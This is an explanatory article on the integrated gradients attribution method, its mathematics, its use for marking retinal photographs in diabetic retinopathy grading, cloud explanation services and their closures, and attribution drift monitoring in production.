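# Integrated gradients in cloud products and in clinical studies of image overlays

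## Integrated gradients and the grading of diabetic eye disease

Integrated gradients is a method for dividing a neural network's output among its inputs. A neural network is a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. It can quickly score a photograph for disease, but its users cannot easily tell which parts of the photograph produced the score. Integrated gradients gives each pixel a number for its share of the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Google has sold it as part of a cloud service since 2019 and will close that service in March 2027. Researchers and one hospital have also used the method to mark photographs of the retina for the people who grade diabetic eye disease.

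### The method

An attribution is a number for each input feature (for an image, each pixel) that measures how much the feature contributed to one output of a model. Contribution only makes sense in comparison with an alternative. When people blame a cause for an event, they compare the event with what would have happened without the cause. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same kind of comparison using a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of anything to detect. For image networks they use a black image.

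Integrated gradients uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient at the photograph itself can mislead. For example, a function of one variable might rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stay at 1 for all larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so by this measure x contributes nothing, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

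Integrated gradients gets around the flat stretch by adding up gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input. For feature i the attribution is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where F is the network, x the input, x′ the baseline, and α a number that runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a black baseline, the line amounts to a series of copies of the photograph that brighten from black to normal.

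Integrated gradients can be calculated exactly for a simple function such as F = x₁·x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3). The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 6 at the input, and the method divides this increase between x₁ and x₂. Points on the straight line from baseline to input have coordinates (2α, 3α), where α runs from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, or 3α, which integrates to 3/2. Multiplying by the change in x₁, which is 2, gives x₁ an attribution of 3. The gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁, or 2α, which integrates to 1. Multiplying by the change in x₂, which is 3, gives x₂ an attribution of 3 as well. A common shortcut, multiplying each input by the gradient at the end point, would give 6 to each, for a total of 12, twice the actual increase in output.

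The attributions here add up to 6 because integrated gradients has a property called completeness, which means the attributions always sum to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus and holds for ordinary deep networks. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%, and they advise developers to check that the attributions add up to roughly the right total.

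Completeness holds for any baseline, but the shares depend on which one the user picks. If the baseline in the example is moved to (1, 1), there are 5 units to divide, of which x₁ receives 2 and x₂ receives 3. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one baseline to the other. The 2017 paper recommends an input that carries no signal and has an output near zero, and acknowledges that an image of random noise fits this description as well as a black one does. With a black baseline, a black pixel has x − x′ = 0, so its attribution is zero however much the network relies on its being dark.

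Integrated gradients is closely related to the Shapley value from game theory, which credits each player in a joint project with the player's average added contribution over all the orders in which the players could have joined. In the product example, whichever variable joins first adds nothing and whichever joins second adds 6, so each averages 3, the same result as integrated gradients, but the two methods can differ. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line, while the Shapley value assigns one half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results "somewhat subjective". Their practical argument for integrated gradients is that it takes less computation, since an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000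 features, too many to run through every order. Integrated gradients corresponds to a different extension of Shapley's idea, the Aumann–Shapley rule, which economists had already used to share the cost of a project among its users.

The 2017 paper also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports these counterexamples and gives four sets of conditions, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies. The method satisfies completeness whether or not the original uniqueness claims hold.

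A list of attributions leaves out how the inputs work together. At the input (2, 3), the product x₁x₂ and the sum 1.5x₁ + x₂ both receive attributions of 3 and 3, although the variables contribute independently only in the sum. Attributions also describe the model rather than the world. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, the word "charles" counted towards a yes-or-no question. The attribution correctly reflected a coincidence that the network had picked up from its training data. Similarly, a strong attribution on a patch of retina is evidence that the network used the patch, but it does not establish whether the patch contains disease.

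### The photograph and the scale

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. WHO's *Diabetic retinopathy screening* (2020), a guide for health officials in Europe, estimates that 20% to 35% of Europeans with diabetes have some retinopathy and about 2% have the most advanced form. Screening is useful because people can have retinopathy without symptoms. According to the review *How early can we detect diabetic retinopathy?*, laser treatment reduces the five-year risk of severe visual loss from high-risk advanced disease from around 50% to around 5%.

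Where money allows, WHO prefers digital photography as the screening test, partly because a clinic can store the pictures and check the grading later. A retinal photograph shows the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, the blood vessels that branch out from it, and the macula, the central area used for seeing fine detail. High blood sugar damages the smallest vessels, and Bascaran (2023), in *Grading diabetic retinopathy*, traces the visible signs to two kinds of damage. Weak vessel walls bulge into microaneurysms, which look like tiny red dots. As the walls weaken further, they leak, leaving haemorrhages (larger and less regular red marks) and hard exudates (white or yellowish deposits of fat). Blocked vessels deprive the tissue around them of oxygen, which produces pale, fluffy patches called cotton wool spots and prompts the eye to grow new vessels. The new vessels are dangerous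 because they can bleed into the eye and cause sudden loss of sight.

Graders use these signs to assign one of five severity levels. The scale comes from *Proposed international clinical diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema disease severity scales* (2003), which 31 specialists from 16 countries developed. Researchers already had a more detailed system for clinical trials, but according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO), most doctors did not use it because it had too many levels and required comparison with standard photographs. WHO reproduces the simpler scale as follows.

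| Step | What the grader finds | Referable |
|---|---|---|
| None | No abnormalities | No |
| Mild | Microaneurysms only | No |
| Moderate | Microaneurysms and other signs, such as haemorrhages, hard exudates or cotton wool spots, but less than severe | Yes |
| Severe | Any of: 20 or more haemorrhages in each quarter of the retina; beaded veins in two quarters; abnormal small vessels within the retina in one quarter | Yes |
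| Proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel that fills the eye | Yes |

Referable retinopathy means retinopathy that is moderate or worse. This is the threshold because guidelines recommend closer follow-up for these cases, while milder ones can wait for the next yearly screening. Some studies also count swelling of the macula as referable. A flat photograph cannot show swelling directly, so graders look for hard exudates near the centre of the macula.

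The boundaries between grades are conventions that vary by country. Cleland (2023), in *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*, compares the international scale with the Scottish and English protocols. An eye with a few haemorrhages is graded moderate on the international scale, but in Scotland it is graded R1, the lowest grade with any disease.

### Why graders disagree, and who is right

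In *Grading images for diabetic retinopathy*, Jamison, Cushley and colleagues (2023) advise new graders to follow the same order every time, starting with the disc, then the vessels above and below it, the macula, and finally a second photograph centred on the disc. They recommend looking again with the colour removed, because this can reveal a microaneurysm that even an experienced grader had missed. Much of their advice concerns features that resemble signs of diabetic disease. Drusen, which are deposits unrelated to diabetes, can be mistaken for exudates. Dust on the lens leaves greyish marks, which can be identified because they appear at the same spot in a photograph of the other eye. They consider the hardest decision to be telling new vessels from abnormal vessels within the retina, which distinguishes proliferative from severe disease.

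Specialists given the same picture often differ, especially when the patient has disease serious enough to need referral. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) had eight ophthalmologists grade the same set of photographs. All eight agreed on 85.6% of the images without referable disease, but on only 19.6% of the images with it. Unanimity among eight people is a demanding test, and average agreement on the referable images was higher, at 77.7%.

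Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, examined why graders disagree. They compared the majority vote of three ophthalmologists with the decision of a specialist panel and found 193 differences. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36%, image artefacts for 20%, and confusion between a microaneurysm and a haemorrhage for 16%. In an eye with no other signs, the distinction between a microaneurysm and a haemorrhage decides whether the disease is mild or moderate, and so whether the patient counts as referable. Written definitions do not fully settle how to grade such eyes. A pilot study in Oslo, *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading*, used the international scale and counted small dot haemorrhages as mild, though they would be moderate under the table above.

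Any study of graders or models needs a reference standard, a grade that the study treats as correct. Gulshan and colleagues used the majority vote, while Krause and colleagues used adjudication, in which three retina specialists graded every image alone and then discussed each image on which they differed until all three agreed. Each specialist's first reading caught only 74% to 82% of the cases that the final grades identified as moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of the first readings would have caught 88%. The specialists identified the remaining 12% only through discussion, which seems to me to be independent evidence that voting is a weaker standard for subtle disease.

 

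Adjudication is expensive, so many studies use a simpler reference standard. The Italian study *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* treated one experienced ophthalmologist's grades as correct. An accuracy figure from such a study partly measures agreement with a single grader.

Studies in this literature often report sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a test flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it correctly passes. When the test is for referral, "healthy" includes mild disease. In the test set of Krause and colleagues, 210 images had moderate or worse retinopathy and the algorithm flagged 204 of them, a sensitivity of 97.1%. It passed 1,480 of the other 1,603 images, a specificity of 92.3%. Despite these high figures, more than a third of its flags were false alarms, because it also flagged 123 images that did not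 meet the threshold. This happens when most people in a screening programme have no referable disease.

### Google's model and what an attribution can show

Google began working on diabetic eye disease because many countries where diabetes is common have too few specialists to detect it, according to Google's *Deep Learning for Detection of Diabetic Eye Disease* (2016). The model learned only from photographs and their grades, so its developers could not tell which features it relied on. It therefore became an early example for demonstrating integrated gradients, which other Google researchers published in 2017.

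Gulshan and colleagues trained the model on 128,175 images, each graded three to seven times by a pool of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees. The model outputs a number between 0 and 1 for referable disease, and the user chooses the threshold for referral. On the larger test set, a strict threshold gave 90.3% sensitivity and 98.1% specificity, and a looser one gave 97.5% and 93.4%. The researchers did not explicitly teach the network to identify lesions such as microaneurysms or exudates. They thought it had probably learned to recognise lesions, but wrote that "the exact features being used are still unknown". They had collected images from hundreds of clinics partly to reduce the risk of the network relying on quirks of particular cameras.

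Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to this network with a black baseline and drew the result over a grey copy of the photograph, with positive attributions in green and negative ones in red. In their published example, the attributions are concentrated on a few small spots that appear to be lesions. They are positive at the rims of the spots and negative inside, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the network responds to the edges of a lesion. They suggested that retina specialists might use such pictures to build trust in the network's predictions and to decide borderline grades.

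The steps from the mathematics of the method to that suggestion need separate evidence. An attribution is mathematically sound if it adds up correctly and depends only on the function the network computes. This has been proved for integrated gradients, and no clinical study could overturn the proof.

Testing whether an attribution highlights lesions requires comparing it with an expert's markings. A correct attribution can still fail this test. If a network has learned to raise its score for a speck of dust, the attribution will highlight the dust. The 2017 paper gives one retinal photograph as evidence, which shows that attributions can fall on lesions but not how often they do.

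The marks may not help the grader who sees them. A mark adds nothing if it sits on a microaneurysm that the grader had already found, and it may make a grader more confident in a wrong grade. Sundararajan and colleagues hoped the marks would help specialists but did not test whether they did. Testing this requires a reader study, in which clinicians judge the same kind of images with and without the aid. Google's researchers published one in 2019.

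## How cloud services compute attributions, and why Google is closing its own

Google began selling integrated gradients to business customers in November 2019, in a service now called Vertex Explainable AI. The integral that defines the method has no simple solution for a large network, so the service estimates it. The attributions should sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline, and the service reports how far they are from that total. Google will shut the service down on 16 March 2027 and has not published a reason.

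### From a request to a list of attributions

A customer registers a trained model on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running machine-learning models, and attaches a configuration that names an attribution method, a number of steps and, optionally, one or more baselines. The default baseline is all zeros, which for an image means black. The customer then deploys the model to an endpoint, an online address that receives inputs and returns outputs. Customers who skip the configuration at first can add it later. They can also change the baseline or the number of steps for a single request, but not the method.

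The endpoint returns a prediction, and adds attributions if the request asks for an explanation. Suppose a clinic had registered a retinopathy classifier with a black baseline and 50 steps. For each photograph, the service would run the network forwards and backwards on 50 darkened copies, spaced between black and the full image, to compute the gradient of the disease score at each. For each pixel, it would then take a weighted average of the 50 gradients and multiply it by the pixel's value minus the baseline value. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* describes the last step as multiplication by the original input, which is equivalent when the baseline is all zeros.

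The service treats tables of data the same way. One of Google's examples is a network that predicts how long a bike ride will take from the weather and records of earlier rides. The attributions for such a network are in minutes.

Google Cloud does not charge extra for explanations, according to its *Explainable AI*, but customers pay for the computing time. A plain prediction needs one forward pass through the network, while an explanation request with 50 steps needs 50 gradients. Adding a second baseline roughly doubles the work of an explanation.

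### The approximation error

Along with the attributions, the service returns the network's output for the input, its output for the baseline, and an approximation error. For integrated gradients, Google Cloud calculates the error by comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference between the two outputs. As a share of that difference, the error is

$$\text{error} = \frac{\left|\sum_i A_i - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big)\right|}{\left|F(x) - F(x')\right|}$$

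where Aᵢ is the attribution that the service returned for feature i. If the service could compute the integral exactly, completeness would make the error zero. Google advises customers to consider changing their settings when it exceeds 0.05, the same 5% tolerance that Sundararajan and colleagues used.

The product F = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), shows where the error comes from. The simplest way to estimate the integral is a right-endpoint sum, which cuts the line into equal steps and takes the gradient at the far end of each. With 4 steps, the points are α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The gradient with respect to x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.875 over these points, and multiplying by 2 gives x₁ an attribution of 3.75. The attribution for x₂ is also 3.75. The total is therefore 7.5, which is 25% more than the 6 that completeness requires. The estimate is too high because the gradient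 rises along the line and the sum uses its highest value in each step. For this function, n steps produce a relative error of exactly 1/n, so 50 steps give a total of 6.12 and an error of 2%.

Google instead uses Gaussian quadrature, which spaces and weights the points unevenly so that n points give the exact integral of any polynomial up to degree 2n − 1. In the product example, the gradients are linear functions of α, so a single point at α = 0.5 is enough. The gradient there is (1.5, 1), and the attributions are exactly 3 and 3.

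Real networks are harder, because many consist of units that stay flat up to a threshold and then slope upwards. The gradient of such a network jumps along the line, and polynomials fit jumps badly. For example, the earlier function climbs to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. With baseline 0 and input 3, its gradient is 1 for the first third of the line and 0 afterwards, and the correct attribution is 1. Three Gaussian points give 0.83. Four points give 1.5, which is worse, because the second point falls just before the jump and its weight covers a stretch of the line beyond it. With 50 points, no single point has more than about 3% of the weight, so a badly placed point causes a smaller error.

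This is a reason to use more steps than the smooth example suggests. Google Cloud allows 1 to 100 steps. In its programming reference, it recommends starting at 50 and raising the number until the attributions add up closely enough.

A small approximation error does not guarantee that the individual attributions are right, since the check covers only their total. For F = x₁² − x₂² + x₃, with a baseline of zeros and input (1, 1, 1), the exact attributions are 1, −1 and 1. A right-endpoint sum with 4 steps gives 1.25, −1.25 and 1. The first two are each off by 25%, but their errors cancel, so the approximation error is zero.

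The measure also becomes unstable when the outputs for the input and the baseline are nearly equal, because the denominator is close to zero. Google suggests that customers may need a different baseline if the two outputs differ by less than 0.05. If a classifier scores a photograph at 0.62 and a black image at 0.60, only 0.02 is left to divide among the pixels. Attributions that sum to exactly 0.02 could still explain very little about why the photograph scored 0.62.

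### Baselines, noise and regions

Google mostly advises customers to try different baselines, starting with median values, then random values, then the minimum and maximum together, and finally those two plus a random baseline. For images, the minimum and maximum are black and white. Google recommends random pixels instead if the training images contain a lot of black and white.

Black pixels always receive an attribution of zero against a black baseline, as do white pixels against a white one. Using both baselines keeps either colour from being excluded automatically. Customers can also turn on SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to copies of the input and averages the gradients over them. Google says only that this can help improve the gradients.

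For images, the service offers a second method, XRAI, which scores regions instead of single pixels. It computes integrated gradients against a black and a white baseline, and separately divides the image into many small patches. It then ranks the patches by their attribution per pixel. A patch of 10 pixels with a total attribution of 0.1 would rank above a patch of 100 pixels with a total of 0.2, because its attribution per pixel is five times as high. Customers can also replace the black baseline with a heavily blurred copy of the input.

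Google recommends XRAI for natural photographs, which show real-world scenes with several objects, and integrated gradients for low-contrast images such as X-rays. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* warns that XRAI works poorly on panoramas and on pictures that are all one shade, and that very large images slow it down. Shade is probably a problem because XRAI forms its patches by looking for visible boundaries, which are hard to find in an X-ray. If it places a small abnormality inside a large patch of normal tissue, the ranking applies to the whole patch. A microaneurysm on a retinal photograph could be hidden in the same way, though Google's guidance does not mention retinal images.

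Integrated gradients has a different drawback on images. By default, the service outlines areas with high positive attributions, but it does not rank the outlines, and a single one can span several objects. Google acknowledges that this can make it hard to judge which area matters more, whereas XRAI produces a smoother picture that people find easier to read.

The third method in the service, sampled Shapley, is for models that have no usable gradient, such as collections of decision trees. It estimates Shapley values by adding the features in random orders. Google allows 1 to 50 orders and suggests 25. Customers who build tabular models with AutoML, Google's automatic model-building tool, get this method without configuring anything.

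In its documentation, Google describes all three methods as approximations of the Shapley value and tells customers that more steps will bring integrated gradients closer to it. This is imprecise, because more steps bring the estimate closer to the true integral, which may not be close to the Shapley value. In the earlier example of the smaller of two numbers, where the two methods disagree, integrated gradients gives the same answer whether the service takes one step or a hundred. The approximation error is zero for any number of steps, because it measures distance from completeness, which both methods satisfy.

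### The limits Google stated

Google acknowledges that each attribution concerns one prediction, so a customer who wants to know how a model behaves in general has to combine attributions over a whole dataset. It also says that attributions describe the model rather than the world, and that a customer cannot judge from them alone whether a model is fair or of sound quality.

The documentation also says that attributions could "change dramatically" when a customer increases the number of steps, and that their values and interpretation might change significantly with the baseline. It adds that attributions do not always show whether a fault lies in the model or in its training data, and that an adversary can manipulate them much as one can manipulate predictions. These limitations are serious if a doctor or loan applicant is given the attributions as a finished explanation, but they matter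 less to an engineer who treats a strange attribution as a reason to investigate further.

Engineers were the main audience from the start. Google published a 27-page white paper on the methods and their appropriate uses, aimed mainly at model developers and data scientists, according to AI Business' *Google Cloud tackles adoption roadblocks with AI explainability toolkit*. DevClass, a news site for software developers, commented that the output was far from a lay explanation and would make sense only to the people building the model.

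### From AI Explanations to the shutdown notice

The first version of the product was called AI Explanations. Tracy Frey, then a director of product strategy at Google Cloud, announced it on 21 November 2019 in *Increasing transparency with Google Cloud Explainable AI* (Frey, 2019). It was for models on two Google services, AutoML Tables and AI Platform Prediction, and Frey presented it as a way to help businesses that hesitated to use models they could not inspect.

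The announcement includes statements from four customers. Sky, the broadcaster, said that tools including feature attributions let its data scientists build models with confidence and provide understandable explanations. Vivint Smart Home called interpretability critical to improving its models. Wellio, a food technology company, argued that the more explainable model is usually the most useful. iRobot, the robot vacuum maker, said it was using neural networks to develop features for future products and was excited by Google's progress. None of the four described a fault that an attribution had exposed or a decision it had changed. Frey introduced them as customers who were looking forward to using the product, so their statements are mainly evidence of demand in 2019.

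Google later replaced both services that had hosted AI Explanations. It closed the old AutoML Tables in July 2024 and AI Platform Prediction in April 2025, and directed their users to Vertex AI, where the attribution feature continued as Vertex Explainable AI. On 16 March 2026 Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI without a successor service. It stopped adding features on that date, and the service will stop answering requests on 16 March 2027. In its notice, Google suggests that customers consider two open-source tools, SHAP and LIME.

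It gives no reason. Google's release note for the same day, reproduced in Releasebot's *Vertex AI Updates & Release Notes*, only refers readers to the list of deprecations. According to that list, Google retired its AutoML tools for text and video in 2025 and sent their users to Gemini, its family of large general-purpose models. In February 2026 it also deprecated two versions of a service for storing the input features of predictive models. A banner on Google Cloud's *Improve explanations for AutoML image classification* states that Vertex AI is becoming part of a product called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. It seems plausible that Google is moving away from tools for small models that customers train themselves, and is closing the attribution service as part of that change. But no Google document makes that connection, and low usage or maintenance costs would explain the closure equally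 well.

The closure is weak evidence about integrated gradients as a method. It also covers sampled Shapley, XRAI and a feature that explains a prediction by finding similar training examples. Google recommends other attribution tools as replacements, which suggests it has not concluded that attributions are useless. But companies rarely close a service that many customers pay to use, and Google has not published how many used this one.

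### The open-source alternatives

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, and also the name of a free software library. For an image, it typically treats patches as the players and measures how the output changes as patches are added in different combinations. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simpler model to the results. O'Reilly's *Explainability for Image Data* contrasts this use of altered inputs with integrated gradients and XRAI, which pass gradients back through the network.

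A customer who follows Google's suggestion may therefore get different numbers for the same prediction. Compared with integrated gradients, a Shapley calculation for the minimum of two numbers moves half the credit from x₁ to x₂. For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3), integrated gradients gives 3 and 3, while a straight-line fit of the kind LIME uses, made to points scattered evenly around the input, has slopes of 3 and 2. These slopes describe how the output responds to small changes near the input. They have no baseline and need not add up to the output, 6. A customer with years of attributions from Google's service can't expect to continue the same series with either tool.

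Customers who want to keep using integrated gradients can use Captum, a free library from Meta for models written in the PyTorch framework. Captum lets users set the baseline and the number of steps, which is 50 by default, and it offers Gaussian quadrature as well as simpler sums. It can also return the absolute difference between the sum of the attributions and the required total, which users can divide by that total to get the error as Google defines it. The library includes other attribution methods, such as versions of Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME. Google's service ran integrated gradients on models written in TensorFlow, a competing framework, so some customers would have to convert their models or rewrite the calculation, which is short in any framework that supplies gradients. In March 2027, customers will mostly lose the convenience of having Google run the calculation next to the deployed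 model.

### What Microsoft and Amazon chose

For tabular data, Microsoft's cloud, Azure, trains a second model, made of decision trees, to imitate the customer's model, and then applies a fast version of SHAP to the imitation. This works for any model whose outputs Azure can observe. It also adds a source of error that Google's approach avoids, because the attributions describe the imitation, which may reach the same prediction as the customer's model in a different way.

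Microsoft listed integrated gradients and XRAI among the explanation options for image classifiers that customers built with Azure's AutoML tool. Microsoft's *Generate Responsible AI vision insights with YAML and Python (preview)* describes a choice between Gaussian quadrature and a sum that samples the middle of each step, which removes the upward bias of the right-endpoint sum. It states that results begin to settle after 50 steps. Microsoft judges that integrated gradients and XRAI usually give better visual explanations than two other gradient methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, but need much more computation. The guide reports no measurements to support this.

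Microsoft released these image tools as a preview that it did not recommend for production work, and it is unclear whether the company still supports them. Microsoft still lists them among its techniques, but it describes the dashboard that displays explanations as supporting only tabular data, and it refers users with images or text to an open-source toolbox. A Microsoft moderator confirmed in Microsoft Q&A's *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio* (2025) that the company had retired an older tab for viewing explanations of AutoML models that March and wanted customers to use the dashboard.

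Amazon built its product, SageMaker Clarify, around SHAP. *Model Explainability*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes using the same algorithm for tables, images and text. Like Microsoft's approach, SHAP in Clarify needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on decision trees as well as neural networks. According to AWS's *Explainability report*, a separate Amazon tool that automatically builds image classifiers explains them with class activation maps, which are coarse heatmaps from inside the network, related to Grad-CAM. Of the three companies, only Google made integrated gradients a central part of its service.

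Amazon also closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can still use the service, which Amazon will maintain but does not plan to add features to. AWS's *Clarify availability change* attributes the decision to "careful consideration" and gives no other reason. It directs users to the SHAP library, on the grounds that Clarify already runs on it. Classmethod (2026), a Japanese cloud consultancy, lists several other SageMaker features that closed to new customers on the same day, including tools for labelling data, debugging and managing user roles. The range of features suggests that Amazon was cutting back the platform in general more than rejecting explanation tools in particular.

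### Amazon's monitoring of attribution drift

The list included Model Monitor, which used Clarify to watch for attribution drift, a change over time in how much a deployed model relies on a feature. The monitor compares the ranking of features in the training data with their ranking in live data. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* illustrates this with an invented model for college admissions.

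| Feature | Attribution in training data | Attribution in live data |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Grade average | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The monitor takes the features' training attributions in live order, divides the first by log₂ 2, the second by log₂ 3 and the third by log₂ 4 so that lower positions count for less, and adds the results. Here the live order is class rank, grade average, SAT score, and the sum is 0.05 + 0.315 + 0.35, or about 0.715. The original order gives 0.70 + 0.315 + 0.025, or about 1.04. The score, called normalized discounted cumulative gain, is the first sum divided by the second, or 0.69. A score of 1 means the order has not changed, and Amazon raises an alert when the score is below 0.90.

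The measure is less sensitive than the example suggests. If only the SAT score and the grade average swap places, the measure is 0.93 and there is no alert, although the model now relies most on a different feature. The formula also uses only the order of the live attributions, not their size. If reliance on grades fell from 0.50 to 0.06 while class rank stayed at 0.05, the order would be the same and the measure would still be 1. To catch such changes, an engineer would have to look at the attributions directly or set a different rule.

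Existing customers can still use the monitor, but everyone else has to assemble a replacement. In *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*, AWS promises that a collection of open-source solutions will provide equivalent or expanded functions, including the detection of attribution drift. Yet none of the seven solutions listed has attribution drift as its stated focus. Those for predictive models mainly track changes in input data and accuracy, and either can change without the model relying on its features differently. Amazon partly fills this gap in its instructions for leaving Clarify, where it tells customers to run SHAP on a schedule and log the results with their other measurements. Customers then have to choose an alert threshold and maintain the code.

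## What engineers gained from attributions in production

Engineers often cannot check a deployed model's predictions right away. A lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower repays, and a fraud team weeks to learn whether a payment was genuine. Attributions are available immediately because computing them requires only the model and its inputs. Google and Uber have each described a case in which a change in attributions led engineers to a fault in their data. Both were reporting their own successes, and neither ran a controlled comparison to test whether engineers would have caught the fault without attributions.

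### How a drift monitor works

Google added monitoring of attribution drift to Vertex AI in September 2021, for models that use tabular data. According to Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift*, the service logs a sample of a model's requests and analyses them every 24 hours by default. According to Taly and Sato's *Monitoring feature attributions* (2021), the monitor averages the absolute value of each feature's attributions over the logged requests. It compares this average with the same average for the training data, or for an earlier period in production, and emails the engineers if the difference exceeds a threshold.

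Taking absolute values matters because positive and negative attributions can cancel out in an average. Suppose a feature raises half of a model's scores by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2. Its average attribution is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 0.2. If the feature's data then go missing and the system fills in the baseline value, all of the feature's attributions become 0. The absolute average falls from 0.2 to 0, while the ordinary average stays at 0.

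Engineers can also monitor the features themselves, for example by checking whether customers' ages or incomes have shifted. Taly and Sato give several reasons to monitor attributions as well. Drift in attributions has the same units as the model's output, so engineers can see how much it matters, and the same measure works for numbers and categories. Attributions can also reveal a change in how features occur together. For example, a model might multiply two features that are each 0 half the time and 1 half the time. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients splits the product equally between them. If the features are independent, both equal 1 in a quarter of cases, and each has an average attribution of 0.125. If they start to always have the same value, both equal 1 in half of cases, and the averages double to 0.25. Monitoring each feature's values separately would not detect this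 change.

### Google's October 2019 case

Taly and Sato's main example comes from a Google system that recommends content to billions of users a day. In October 2019 Claudiu Gruia, a software engineer, received an alert that the attribution of a feature they call F1 had suddenly dropped. The model's accuracy had dropped sharply too. After Gruia retrained the model, two other features took over the role of F1 and accuracy recovered. Engineers later traced the fault to an infrastructure migration. Another team produced F1, and after the migration it was missing for many of the examples the model had to score.

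The case shows that an attribution alert can lead to a quick repair, but it is weak evidence that attributions were necessary. F1 had lost much of its data, so a simple count of missing values would probably have revealed the problem. Attributions would still have helped engineers decide which of many incomplete features to worry about. Taly and Sato do not say how much accuracy dropped. They also do not name the attribution method behind the alert, so the case is not specifically evidence for integrated gradients. They were also introducing a product feature that Google had launched that month.

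### False alarms and missed failures

Taly and Sato also explain how this kind of monitoring can fail. In one of their examples, the correct answer is x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. In the training data x₂ is always 0, so the correct answer always equals x₁, and the model learns to output x₁ and ignore x₂. The table shows the training data and two possible changes in production, with attributions measured from a baseline of zeros.

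| Data | Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Correct answers | Model's answers | Average attribution of x₁ | Average attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (1, 0) and (0, 0) equally often | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Missed failure | (1, 1) and (0, 1) equally often | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| False alarm | (1, 0) only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the missed failure, accuracy falls from 100% to zero while both attributions stay the same. In the false alarm, the attribution of x₁ doubles, although the model is still right every time.

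Monitoring feature values would reveal that x₂ had changed from always 0 to always 1, but not whether the change was harmful. If the correct answer had been x₁, the same inputs would have produced the same predictions and attributions, and the model would have been right every time. Only the correct answers distinguish the two situations. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, a 2025 thesis, treats it as impossible to detect a loss of performance without either the correct answers or further assumptions. Taly and Sato recommend monitoring both features and attributions, which catches more changes but does not remove this limit.

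If a model only adds up its features, attributions can miss a change in how those features occur together. For example, if two features are each 0 half the time and 1 the other half, and they begin to always have the same value, their sum goes from a mix of 0, 1 and 2 to only 0 and 2. Each attribution depends only on its own feature, so both average attributions stay at 0.5.

Retraining can also cause false alarms. When two features carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either, and chance in training may decide which. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking can then at once reflect each model accurately, stay the same across retrainings and put every feature in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging attributions over 25 or more separately trained models, which leaves interchangeable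 features tied. Taly and Sato recommend tracking attributions when a model is retrained, as Google did when other features replaced F1. To interpret a shift after retraining, engineers would first need to know how much attributions change when they retrain on the same data.

### A test with planted faults at Meta

In *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues, 2024), engineers at Meta measured how well attributions locate a fault in models that predict how users will respond to personalised advertising. Users respond quickly, so the engineers can soon detect a fault by comparing expected with actual responses. The hard part is working out which of a model's thousands of features caused it.

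Their system uses feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with a fixed baseline value and records how the prediction changes. It combines the results over 10,000 examples, compares each feature's importance with its importance at the same hour on the previous day, and gives engineers the 30 features whose importance changed most. The team tested it on ten simulated faults and a reconstruction of a real one, and it listed 15 of the 22 corrupted features (68%). They also tested a method that needs less computation, based on each feature's correlation with the prediction, but only on the simulated faults. On those ten faults, ablation found 13 of the 20 corrupted features (65%) and correlation found 7 (35%). Ablation found at least one corrupted feature for every simulated fault, while correlation did so for half of them.

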